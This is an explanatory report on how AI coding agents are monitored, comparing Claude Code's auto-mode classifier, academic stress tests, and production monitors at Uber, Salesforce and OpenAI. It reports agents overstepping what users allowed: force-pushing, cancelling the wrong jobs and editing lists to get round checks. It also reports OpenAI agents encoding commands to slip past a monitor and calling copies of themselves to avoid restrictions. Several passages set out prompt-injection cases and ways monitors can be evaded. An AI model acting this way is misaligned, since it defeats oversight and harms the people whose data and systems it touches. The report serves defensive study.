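Anthropic's Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time many stop paying close attention to them. In auto mode, an action judge, which Anthropic calls the transcript classifier, makes the decision instead. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

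A tool call can take one of three routes:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run without a check. So do commands that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because developers can review them later through version control, which keeps a history of changes.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and the creation of subagents.

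The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages or tool results. Anthropic removes the agent's messages because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example if they included a claim that the user had implicitly approved an action. It removes tool results because they are the main way hostile text enters a session.

If a file contains an instruction for the agent to send a list of passwords to a web address "for validation", the classifier never receives that instruction and so can't be misled by it. The classifier does receive the resulting web request, which sends secrets to an outside address for no reason the user has given. A separate probe scans tool results for injections and adds a warning to the text the agent receives.

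In Anthropic's tests of other combinations, including the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at detecting overreach. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. In the chosen design, the classifier can't check where the agent found a detail. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or made it up.

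The classifier's instructions list more than 20 kinds of action to block, with some exceptions, and describe which systems count as trusted. By default, only the code repository in use does. Anything the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. Anthropic later added "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets outside, which auto mode should refuse even if the user asks. This rule would apply to the disgruntled employee, but the employee can avoid it by switching to another mode or running the command by hand.

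Each check has up to two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no to whether to block the action, and is told to block when in doubt. If it answers yes, the same model reviews the same material again and is told to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed. If the second stage confirms the block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person.

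### Anthropic's results and the problem of consent

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The second contained 52 real cases of overreach, in which an agent tried to do something dangerous that its user hadn't authorised. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreach missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
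|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| After both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 percent of the false alarms but also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage had stopped. How serious a 0.4 percent false-positive rate is in practice depends on how rare real attacks are.

The 17 percent figure represents only about nine missed actions, so the true rate for actions of this kind could reasonably be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

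In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might tell an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the agent then tries a force-push, which can overwrite the code's shared history. The classifier identifies the force-push as risky but treats the user's remark as permission. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

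This error is hard to correct because people rarely spell out the limits of what they want. A developer who says "clean up the PR" might be happy with a force-push or horrified by it. A stricter classifier would more often interrupt developers who are happy with one. Anthropic reports that it tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

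*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports a comparison with human reviewers. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

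The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89 percent. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked six that auto mode had allowed. The remaining 110 commands got past both. Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

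The difference is far too large to be chance, and the decline over a session is consistent with people ceasing to read. But the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it was damaged, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. The dangerous commands were also obvious, which makes them easier for a classifier that judges the text of a command. Anthropic doesn't report the share of harmless commands blocked in the same study.

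The comparison therefore supports auto mode as a replacement for approving actions without paying attention. In its earlier account, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to systems that customers rely on.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged, using a language model to grade the harm. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

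Two outside companies tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, partly by giving it more information about the repository, the classifier missed 7 percent of these attacks, down from 12 percent. It also improved on the attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic.

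Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. However, an average of only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks. The models themselves resisted almost every attack, so the test provides little evidence of how well auto mode's classifier works. A judge's effect is easier to see in OpenAI's Codex, where 19 percent of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.8 percent with the automatic reviewer.

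### An independent stress test

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April 2026 on requests whose limits were easy to overstep. They wrote 128 prompts for four routine tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. Each prompt came with a fixed list of the items the agent was allowed to change. For example, when a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", the list includes job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s.

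The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 affected at least one item outside the permitted list, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, or 81 percent. Auto mode also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions, or 20 percent. The share of tasks that the agent completed safely rose only slightly, from 29.7 percent without permission checks to 32.8 percent with auto mode.

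Part of the miss rate came from actions that the classifier never received. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files as ordinary files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the proper command for deleting an item, it often edited the list instead. Auto mode doesn't check edits in that folder, so all 51 unauthorised edits went through. The agent edited the lists because that was the easiest way to do what it took the task to be, not to evade the check.

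The error rates remain high even when the file edits are left out. The classifier allowed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions that reached it (70 percent) and blocked 22 of the 69 permitted ones (32 percent). It was somewhat better at stopping commands that affected many items at once than those with a single wrong target, although differences between the tasks explain part of this pattern. On systems labelled as production, which real customers would depend on, auto mode blocked more unauthorised actions but also far more permitted ones.

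Ji and colleagues used one agent model and four artificial tasks. A language model labelled each action as permitted or not, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Some of the "false alarms" may also reflect a difference between how the test and Anthropic define permission. One type of prompt contains only the remark that a stale job "could use attention", which counts in the test as permission to cancel it. Anthropic instructs the classifier not to treat vague remarks as orders, so it may have intended the classifier to block the cancellation.

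### Why the miss rates differ so much

The tests of auto mode used different harmful actions, and some counted different things:

| Test | Harmful actions | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% | 0.4%, measured on separate real calls |
| Apollo's attacks, after improvements | Not given | 7% | Not given |
| Anthropic, obvious dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% | Not given |
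| Anthropic, real overreach | 52 | 17% | 0.4%, measured on separate real calls |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier received | 91 | 70% | 32% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 | 81% | 20% |

The classifier's miss rate is low when the command itself reveals the harm. A command that sends a password file to an unknown address looks wrong under almost any request, so the classifier needs little other information. It missed more of the cases of real overreach, where it also had to determine how far the user's permission extended.

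Ji and colleagues chose cases in which the permitted and forbidden actions look nearly identical. To know that job-dev-4812-s is off limits, the classifier would need the list of jobs and their owners. The agent has that list from an earlier tool call, but Anthropic withholds tool results from the classifier to protect it from hostile text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe this problem, in which a monitor can't distinguish two cases that look the same to it.

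The choice of harmless cases affects the results just as much. Most of the 10,000 calls in Anthropic's test were presumably routine work that resembled no attack, so a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent is plausible for ordinary use. In the stress test, however, almost every permitted action closely resembled a forbidden one. Shire and Kim's detector similarly flagged only 1.2 percent of ordinary harmless prompts but 31 percent of harmless prompts about security.

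None of these figures is the true error rate of auto mode. A team whose agents mostly edit and test code in their own repository should expect results closer to Anthropic's. A team whose agents manage shared clusters, where one wrong character in a name can cancel a colleague's job, has more reason to worry about the stress test's results. Anthropic has changed the classifier since April, and it now receives the repository's status before a command that could discard unsaved work. That information helps with code but doesn't identify who owns a cluster job.

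### Commands that hide what they do

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested more directly what happens when the harm isn't in the text. In one task, a user asks an agent to update a database by running "make migrate", a command that carries out steps stored in a project file. Those steps also delete three of the database's tables. Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks of this type, each paired with a safe version that had the same request and command but ran harmless code.

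Without an approval step, 71.6 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7 percent in auto mode. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with a GLM model as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so the result reflects auto mode's design more than the performance of Anthropic's models. A more suspicious judge that read the full conversation reduced harm to 17.6 percent, but it also blocked 61.8 percent of the matching safe tasks. It could not tell the dangerous and safe tasks apart without examining the code, so it could only become more cautious about both.

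The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated container with no network access. It records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted, then gives a language model a short report and the conversation. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves and otherwise restores the earlier state. It reduced harm to 7.8 percent and blocked only 1 percent of the safe twins. Asking a model to predict the effects instead of observing them reduced harm further, to 3.9 percent, but blocked 61.8 percent of the safe twins.

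These results support King and colleagues' finding that a monitor performs best when given both an agent's instructions and its system activity. The benefit was smaller on a more varied set of 682 tasks. Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code lowered the share of these tasks that ended in harm from 14.8 to 10 percent. The report helps only if the model can interpret it. With a weaker model as the judge, the report reduced false alarms from 53.9 to 4.9 percent, but harm rose from 25.5 to 33.3 percent.

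Malicious code could evade a trial run by detecting the container and running harmlessly until it is elsewhere, or by delaying its damage until after the trial. Caper must also block or simulate network connections during the trial, because nobody can recall data that has already been sent. It examines only shell commands, so it would not check an agent that cancelled someone's job by editing a file, as in Ji and colleagues' test.

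## Results from monitoring systems in daily use

The researchers behind these tests could count a monitor's errors because they knew which cases were harmful. A company that monitors agents in daily use rarely knows that. It can count its alerts and record what its analysts concluded about them, but an attack that raised no alert usually doesn't appear in the figures at all. Uber, Salesforce and OpenAI have each published results under these conditions, from systems that examine different things:

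| | Uber | Salesforce | OpenAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose agents | Employees' coding agents | Agents that customers build | Employees' coding agents |
| What the monitor examines | Prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results | Actions and data access, but no prompts | Prompts, reasoning and tool calls |
| Volume | Over 10,000 sessions a day | About 1.8 million prompts a day | Tens of millions of sessions in total |
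| Delay | The sensor runs once an hour | 12 to 24 hours | Review after the session ends |
| Published result | 49 percent of alerts were false | Fewer than 30 alerts a day | About 1,000 alerts of moderate severity |

### How Uber's system works

Uber calls its system ADR, for Agentic AI Detection and Response. Li and colleagues report that it spread to over 7,200 company computers during more than ten months of use. A small program called the sensor runs every hour on each computer and reads the history files of the coding agents Cursor, Claude Code and Cline. It assembles the entries into sessions, each with the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning, and the tool calls with their results. It also records which MCP servers and software packages are installed. A run takes about 0.2 seconds, so it hardly slows the computer, but an attack can be nearly an hour old before the sensor collects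 any evidence of it.

Uber could instead have sent all agent traffic through a gateway, a central checkpoint on the network. Li and colleagues say a gateway is easier to build but would miss information such as the installed packages and wouldn't work with responses that arrive piece by piece. The sensor, however, depends on the agent's history files, so it would have little to collect if an agent kept no local history or an attacker altered it.

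The detector has two stages. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the first stage uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check everything for phrases typical of prompt injection, requests that involve credentials or permissions, and risky combinations of harmless steps. Its instructions are to dismiss only what is clearly harmless and pass the rest to the second stage.

In the second stage, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 investigates. Before it decides, it can look up the source code of the tools the agent used, a library of known attack methods, and the company's security rules. The source code matters because an MCP server's description may not match what its code does. In the ticket case, the code could show whether the tool that fetched the ticket also sent data somewhere else, and the rules could state whether an agent may open SSH keys at all.

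Uber fills part of the attack library automatically, before deployment. One model writes variations on known attacks, a second runs them in an isolated environment, and a third adds the most useful ones to the library. A formula decides which variations survive to produce the next round:

F = ε × σ × τ^1.2

Here ε is how far the attack gets, σ is how harmless it looks, and τ is how much damage it could do. Because the terms are multiplied, a devastating attack that looks malicious still gets a low score. The exponent gives damage slightly more weight: doubling τ multiplies the score by about 2.3, while doubling ε or σ only doubles it. The library therefore fills with attacks that look like ordinary work, which are the ones a monitor is most likely to miss.

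### Results on Uber's benchmark

Li and colleagues compared ADR with three published guardrails on ADR-Bench, their set of 302 agent tasks. One was ALRPHFS, whose counts we used earlier to illustrate hits and false alarms. GuardAgent uses GPT-4o to check an agent's behaviour against 47 written policies. LlamaFirewall, from Meta, combines a guard classifier with fixed rules.

| Detector | Attacks found, of 42 | Harmless tasks flagged, of 260 | Average cost per task | Average time per task |
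|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | $0.024 | 18.5 seconds |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | $0.001 | 9.2 seconds |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | $0.012 | 9.4 seconds |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | $0.459 | 93.8 seconds |

ADR was clearly the best of the four systems, but it had an advantage. Uber built the attacks from a list of 17 techniques, and ADR's attack library is organised by the same list. The other three came from elsewhere and had no such preparation.

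ADR's detection rate varied by type of attack. It detected all nine attacks that bypassed security controls or disrupted operations, 13 of the 19 in which an attacker gained initial access, and only one of the five that abused permissions. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but Claude Code's auto mode also performed worst on questions of permission.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without access to source code, ADR found 24 attacks instead of 28 and, judging by its published scores, also raised about five false alarms. Removing the attack library lowered recall by a similar amount. Removing the company's security rules made almost no difference, which Li and colleagues say is because most attacks in the benchmark broke obvious security principles. The rules might matter more for a company mainly worried about subtle breaches of its own policies.

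Removing the first stage, so that Claude Sonnet 4 investigated every task, raised recall from 67 to about 80 percent but added two false alarms. In the first stage, GPT-4o had been dismissing attacks that the second stage would have detected, although it was instructed to pass on anything doubtful. The first stage also saved little money. It settled only 41 percent of the tasks and sent more than half of the harmless ones on to the more expensive second stage. Skipping it would have raised the average cost from 2.4 to 3.1 cents.

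By contrast, on AgentDojo, the simulated environment that Kale and Vishwanath used for their probes, ADR caught all 38 attacks and flagged 3 of the 55 harmless tasks. AgentDojo contains only prompt injections, while ADR-Bench also includes tampered tools, abused permissions and policy violations. ADR therefore looks much stronger against prompt injections than against other agent security problems.

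### Why half of Uber's alerts were false

At Uber, analysts review the sessions that ADR flags. They labelled 49 percent of these alerts false, 34 percent true, and 17 percent true but not malicious. On the benchmark, none of ADR's alerts were false.

These percentages are shares of the alerts, not of all sessions. Li and colleagues don't say how many alerts the analysts received. If there were 20 a day, about one session in 1,000 would produce a false alert.

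The benchmark was also too small to rule out such a rate. A detector that raises no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 10,000 sessions a day, that would mean more than 100 false alarms daily. Even at a rate of 0.1 percent, ADR would raise ten false alarms a day, and if it also found ten real problems, half of its alerts would be false. The benchmark and production results can both be correct, because attacks are much rarer at Uber than on the benchmark.

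Real sessions are probably also harder to judge than the benchmark's harmless tasks, some of which GPT-4 wrote as variations on existing ones. Li and colleagues report that most of the false alarms came from sessions with a lot of material, such as the analysis of a large codebase. Such a session can easily contain passwords used for testing, scripts that delete things and comments about security holes, all for good reasons.

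Li and colleagues argue that many of these alerts weren't false positives in the benchmark's sense, because the system flagged complicated sessions as a precaution and analysts later cleared them. That explains fairly where the alerts came from, but it makes little difference to the analyst, who has to read through the codebase session just as they would for a plain mistake.

The alerts labelled true but not malicious came mainly from Uber's own security testers, who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses. ADR correctly identified what they were doing but had no information showing that they were allowed to do it. A list of current tests and the people running them would fix this, whereas better analysis of the prompts would not. ADR's precision in production was 51 percent if these alerts count as successes and 34 percent if they don't.

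### What the true alerts were about

The most common true alerts were for exposed credentials. ADR found hundreds of serious cases, in 26 categories, in which a password, key or similar secret had gone outside the company's network by mistake. This helped Uber, which had the owners replace the credentials. But a developer who carelessly pastes a key into a prompt has no harmful intent, and a monitor can detect the key without interpreting the request around it. The production figures are therefore much better evidence that ADR finds leaked secrets than that it detects malicious instructions.

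Li and colleagues describe two staged attacks that used malicious instructions. In one, an internal exercise, the attacker connected a custom tool to an assistant and told the assistant to download and run a script, supposedly to test a sandbox. ADR linked the deceptive prompt to the command that followed and raised an alert.

The other attack copied Agent Flayer, a demonstration by the security company Zenity, and closely resembles the ticket case. A malicious email automatically creates a Jira ticket with hidden instructions. When a developer's Cursor agent fetches the ticket, the instructions make it read local configuration files and send any credentials it finds to an outside address. ADR flagged the hidden instructions, the access to the credentials and the outgoing transfer. A monitor with access to the whole session can recognise this attack, at least under controlled conditions.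 Li and colleagues report no comparable case from a real attacker, so the deployment provides no estimate of how often ADR would succeed against one.

### A pattern filter for credentials

The credential alerts soon became too numerous for people to review, and many came after the secret had left the company. Uber responded by adding a filter to the hooks in Cursor and Claude Code. The filter checks each prompt before the agent receives it and can block it.

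The filter uses regular expressions to find credentials of a known form and an entropy test to measure how random a string looks. A generated key uses many different characters about equally often, whereas ordinary words use a few letters more often than the rest. The filter contains no language model. Across hundreds of thousands of sessions, it flagged 212 different strings, of which 206 were real credentials. Its precision was therefore 97.2 percent, compared with 34 or 51 percent for the alerts from ADR's language models.

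The filter's task is easier than detecting harmful requests, though, because keys have a recognisable form that such requests lack. Li and colleagues also report the filter's precision but not how many credentials it let through, so its recall is unknown. It might miss a password made of ordinary words, such as a pet's name and a year, which matches no known format and doesn't look random.

Like the DLP rules described earlier, the filter misses a harmful request that contains no secret. It would also miss the theft in the ticket case, because the agent opens the key only after the filter has checked the prompt. Li and colleagues concede that such simple checks fail when detection depends on what a tool does, how one step led to another, or what a company's policy permits.

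### How Salesforce monitors agents without reading prompts

Salesforce had to monitor agents on its Agentforce platform without reading the prompts, which belong to the customers who build the agents. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a conference talk by two of the company's security data scientists (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026), described a system that uses statistical baselines to reduce about 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts.

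According to notes made from the transcript of *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, the platform served 55,000 customer organisations and more than 12,000 active agents a day. Each agent has its own purpose and logic, so no fixed rule about suspicious behaviour would suit them all. The team mainly looked for attackers who misuse an agent's permissions through actions that are each authorised but harmful in combination.

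The system compares each session with baselines for the user, the agent and the organisation. In an invented example, an agent that answers questions about orders normally reads about 20 customer records per session, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of five. A session in which it reads 200 records is 36 standard deviations above normal. If the user also rarely reads that many records, and nobody else in the organisation does, the session is unusual by all three baselines and gets a high priority. If the organisation exports its whole customer list every month, the organisation's baseline lowers the priority.

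The agent's baseline was especially useful because an agent built for one job tends to repeat the same few operations, while people's work changes from day to day. A departure from the agent's usual operations is therefore more informative. The team found that judging an agent within its organisation produced far fewer false alarms than judging users alone.

Combining the three baselines filters out some chance deviations, but the baselines aren't independent. All of them measure the same session, and if one employee is the only user of an agent, the user's baseline and the agent's baseline contain nearly the same data, so agreement between those two adds little evidence.

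### What Salesforce measures

Several of the measurements track quantity, such as how often the agent queries the database and what share of the available data it reads. Others track sensitivity by whether the fields contain personal data, how rarely agents read them, and whether this agent has read them before. An attacker who got an agent to copy out a customer database would probably raise the quantity measurements, while one who wanted a single salary record might raise only the sensitivity measurements.

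Rittinghouse and Huang's team had also expected attackers to write complicated database queries, and built a score for complexity. But the agents write the queries themselves, so the score mostly measured how an agent was designed, and the team replaced it with simple counts. They also stopped combining several tables of records for each calculation, which cut the time needed to retrain the system to a third of what it had been.

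Another early problem was that the platform's logs recorded what happened but not which user and agent were responsible. Without both identities, an analyst can't tell a busy employee from a hijacked agent. The security team had to get the engineers to add them to each record.

After the statistics raise an alert, a language model receives the measurements and explains in plain English why the session was unusual. The team deliberately kept the detection method simple so that these explanations would match the reason for the alert, accepting that a more complex method might be more accurate. An investigator can learn from the explanation that an agent read ten times its usual number of records, but not what the user had asked for, because the model never receives the request either.

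### New agents, slow attacks and the delay

A new agent has no history from which to build a baseline, so Salesforce expects it to produce many false alarms for about its first 14 days. The company advises security teams to plan for this so that analysts don't lose trust in the system at the start. On a platform where customers keep building agents, some will always be in this period. An attacker who misuses a new agent does so when analysts have the most reason to discount its alerts.

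Attackers can also try to change what counts as normal. Because the system updates its baselines every day, an attacker who reads a few more records each week might raise an agent's average without departing far from it. The organisation's baseline makes this harder, but a patient attacker with a modest goal could still succeed.

The version described in March 2026 was a pilot that built its baselines overnight and detected problems 12 to 24 hours after they occurred. An alert that late can't prevent data theft and can only help the company limit further damage. The team planned to score sessions as they ran and to respond to extreme ones automatically by ending the session or cancelling the agent's access. It wanted to test this against a red team (staff who play the attacker) before letting it act on customers' agents.

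In the ticket case, the method might detect the attack if an agent that normally reads only tickets suddenly opened a store of credentials. It would almost certainly miss the attack if the attacker used the planted sentence to request something the agent does all day. An agent that issues 50 refunds a day and is tricked into issuing a 51st has done nothing statistically unusual, and the only evidence of the trick is in text that Salesforce doesn't read.

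### What "fewer than 30 alerts" means

In *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, there was about one alert for every 60,000 prompts. The team was still scoring past alerts to find out how many had been correct, so neither precision nor recall was known. The notes on the work are therefore wrong to call the ratio of prompts to alerts a signal-to-noise ratio.

Security teams also largely choose how many alerts they get. The speakers recommended running simulations and tuning the detection logic until it produces the desired number of alerts. Any system that ranks sessions by how unusual they are can be tuned this way. A team that can investigate 30 sessions a day can set the threshold just below the 30th most unusual one, and it will get 30 alerts whether that day contained no attacks or 3,000.

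This is a sensible way to run a security team, since alerts nobody has time to read are useless. But it means Salesforce's figure describes the analysts' workload, not the system's accuracy. The closest thing to an accuracy figure for this kind of method comes from Canale's simulated company, where baselines found 56 percent of the attacks. Those baselines covered employees and servers, so the figure may be too low for agents with narrow, repetitive jobs. It may also be too high for attacks carried out entirely through an agent's normal operations.

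### OpenAI's review of its own coding agents

OpenAI's monitoring was the most comprehensive. In March 2026, the company disclosed that a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was reviewing the work of its employees' coding agents. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the model analyses the agents' tool use and internal reasoning, looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's rules, and sends suspicious cases to people.

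OpenAI's review started only after a session had ended, although Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, describes it as real-time monitoring. Flagged cases could reach people within 30 minutes, according to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*. That is much faster than Salesforce's 12 to 24 hours, but still too slow to prevent an agent from sending a file somewhere. Auto mode in Claude Code instead decides before each action, so it can stop the action but must decide quickly.

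By March, the monitor had reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. If the total was 20 million, that is one alert for every 20,000 sessions. The low rate is an encouraging sign that the agents rarely misbehave visibly. However, it depends on the monitor's threshold, and a monitor that missed most misbehaviour would also produce a low rate.

The problems OpenAI found included agents that encoded commands to get past a monitor, called other copies of themselves to avoid a restriction, or tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI attributed this behavior to agents being too eager to finish their assigned tasks, and had found no sign of other aims. These cases are similar to that of the agent that borrows an SSH key to write a more thorough summary.

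OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees had reported independently. This is the closest the March disclosure comes to a recall figure, and it is only partly reassuring. Employees report what they notice, such as a deleted file or a strange message, and a model reading the full record would be expected to notice those too. The comparison can't include failures that no employee noticed.

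Ellis reports that the monitor reviewed more than 99.9 percent of the coding agents' traffic. However, 0.1 percent of 20 million sessions is still 20,000 sessions, and the unreviewed traffic came mainly from unusual or local setups, so it may not resemble the rest. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testers found several weaknesses in the monitoring as it stood in July 2026.

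### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layered monitoring that the company had in place by October 2026. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews sessions, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally people who respond. OpenAI also takes a random sample of 5 percent, so the later layers don't depend entirely on what the probes pick out.

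A first check with probes takes little compute, and OpenAI can use them because it runs its own models. Uber uses other companies' models, so it had to use a language model for the first check.

Each layer can also miss attacks. If every layer must flag a session before a person looks at it, the system's recall can't exceed that of its weakest layer, and it is usually lower. For example, if the probes catch 90 percent of harmful sessions, the reviewer recognises 95 percent of those, and the investigating agent confirms 95 percent of what remains, about 81 percent reach a person. ADR's first stage and auto mode's second stage both missed attacks.

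Using probes for the first check is particularly risky, because anything they miss is not checked again unless it is in the random sample. Kale and Vishwanath's probes missed more injections in unfamiliar applications than in familiar ones. OpenAI's probes could have a similar weakness, although they are meant to detect misbehaviour by the agent itself rather than injections.

The layers that read text get more of it than auto mode's classifier does. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's description of three kinds of monitor it tested on its model GPT-6 Astra. One gets the inputs and the model's reasoning. Another gets the inputs, the outputs, and the tool calls with their results. The third, which OpenAI uses in production, gets all of these. Unlike auto mode's classifier, the production monitor can therefore check where an agent found a detail, but it is also exposed to any persuasion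 in the session.

OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming. Recorded incidents test whether the monitor would catch incidents that someone has already caught. Simulated attacks can provide a true recall figure, but only for attacks that the testers thought of. Audits of current traffic come closest to measuring what the monitor misses in ordinary use.

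### Estimating what a monitor missed

A company can't count the attacks its monitoring missed, because it doesn't know about them. It can estimate the number in a few ways, but each relies on an assumption that is hard to check.

Random samples rely on the fewest assumptions. Suppose a monitor's first layer clears a million sessions in a month, and a reviewer examines a random 5 percent of them, or 50,000, and finds no attacks. By a statistical rule of thumb, we can then be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below three divided by the sample size. Here that is 3 in 50,000, so as many as 60 of the million cleared sessions could still be attacks. If there were ten attacks, the sample would have about a 60 percent chance of containing none of them (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times).

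The arithmetic also holds only if the reviewer recognises an attack when they see one. If the reviewer is a language model that misses the same attacks as the layer above it, a larger sample doesn't help. Human reviewers miss attacks too, and their mistakes also affect the labels on alerts. A hurried analyst might believe the kind of cover story that misled the model in Azarafrooz's experiments and mark a correct alert as false.

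A monitor's recall, the share of all incidents it flags, can also be estimated by comparing it with a second, independent way of finding incidents. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. If employees report 40 incidents on their own and the monitor has flagged 36 of them, it presumably flags about 90 percent of all incidents. By this reasoning, OpenAI's monitor would have a recall of 100 percent, since it flagged everything employees reported. But the method works only if the incidents employees notice are no easier for the monitor to flag than the rest. Both employees and the monitor would miss a theft designed to leave no trace, so the estimate would stay at 100 percent however many such thefts there were.

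Users' reactions also provide evidence. OpenAI describes using a reasoning model to search real conversations for signs, sometimes subtle, that the user wasn't well served, even when the user hadn't realised it. The aim is to find failures that nobody thought to test for and that appear only in the full variety of real use. Deployed systems have an advantage over any benchmark here. Uber learned from its deployment that large codebases cause false alarms and that its own testers look like attackers, and Salesforce learned that agents write complicated queries for innocent reasons. Users' reactions help less with a well-made attack. In the ticket case, the user asks for a summary and gets a good one, so they have no reason to react.

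Companies that store records can check them later for attacks they missed. Uber keeps its agents' sessions for 13 months, so it can search old sessions again when it learns of a new kind of attack or gets a better model. Anything it finds is a confirmed miss, and the count of these misses is a minimum that can only rise as detection improves. Salesforce could repeat the search only in its records of actions, because it never examined the prompts.

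## What false alarms cost when attacks are rare

A company can usually catch more attacks by lowering its monitor's alert threshold, but the monitor then also flags more harmless sessions. Harmless sessions vastly outnumber attacks, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more alerts than a security team can read. The best threshold depends on how rare attacks are, how much work each alert creates and how much damage a missed attack does.

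### Why most alerts are false

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The monitor correctly flags a share b × r of all sessions and wrongly flags a share (1 − b) × f. Precision is the correct alerts divided by all alerts:

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

This is a form of Bayes' rule. People often ignore b when they interpret a test result, which is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the rule to software that searches computer logs for intruders. It uses a hypothetical office whose computers log 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If the software catches both and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alerts are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only 2 percent of its alerts are real.

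Recall affects precision much less than the false-alarm rate does. At one false alarm per 100,000 events, lowering recall from 100 to 70 percent reduces precision only from 66 to 58 percent. Axelsson concluded that intrusion detection software is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. Several of the detectors that researchers had tested by then had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for this office.

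A company's agents might run 10,000 sessions a day, roughly Uber's volume, with one attack among them. Auto mode in Claude Code had a false-positive rate of 8.5 percent per tool call after its first stage and 0.4 percent after both stages. If those rates applied to whole sessions, the company would get about 850 false alarms a day at 8.5 percent and about 40 at 0.4 percent.

The odds that an alert is real equal the odds that any session is an attack, multiplied by r/f, the recall divided by the false-positive rate. Auto mode has a recall of 83 percent on real overreach and a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, so its r/f is about 208. If 1 in 10,000 sessions is an attack, an analyst would read about 48 false alerts for each real one. For half of the alerts to be real, r/f would have to be about 10,000. At the same recall, that allows about one false alarm in 12,000 harmless sessions.

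The table shows precision for other base rates, with recall at 83 percent throughout.

| Attacks among all sessions | f = 8.5% | f = 0.4% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 68% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 17% | 89% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 45% |
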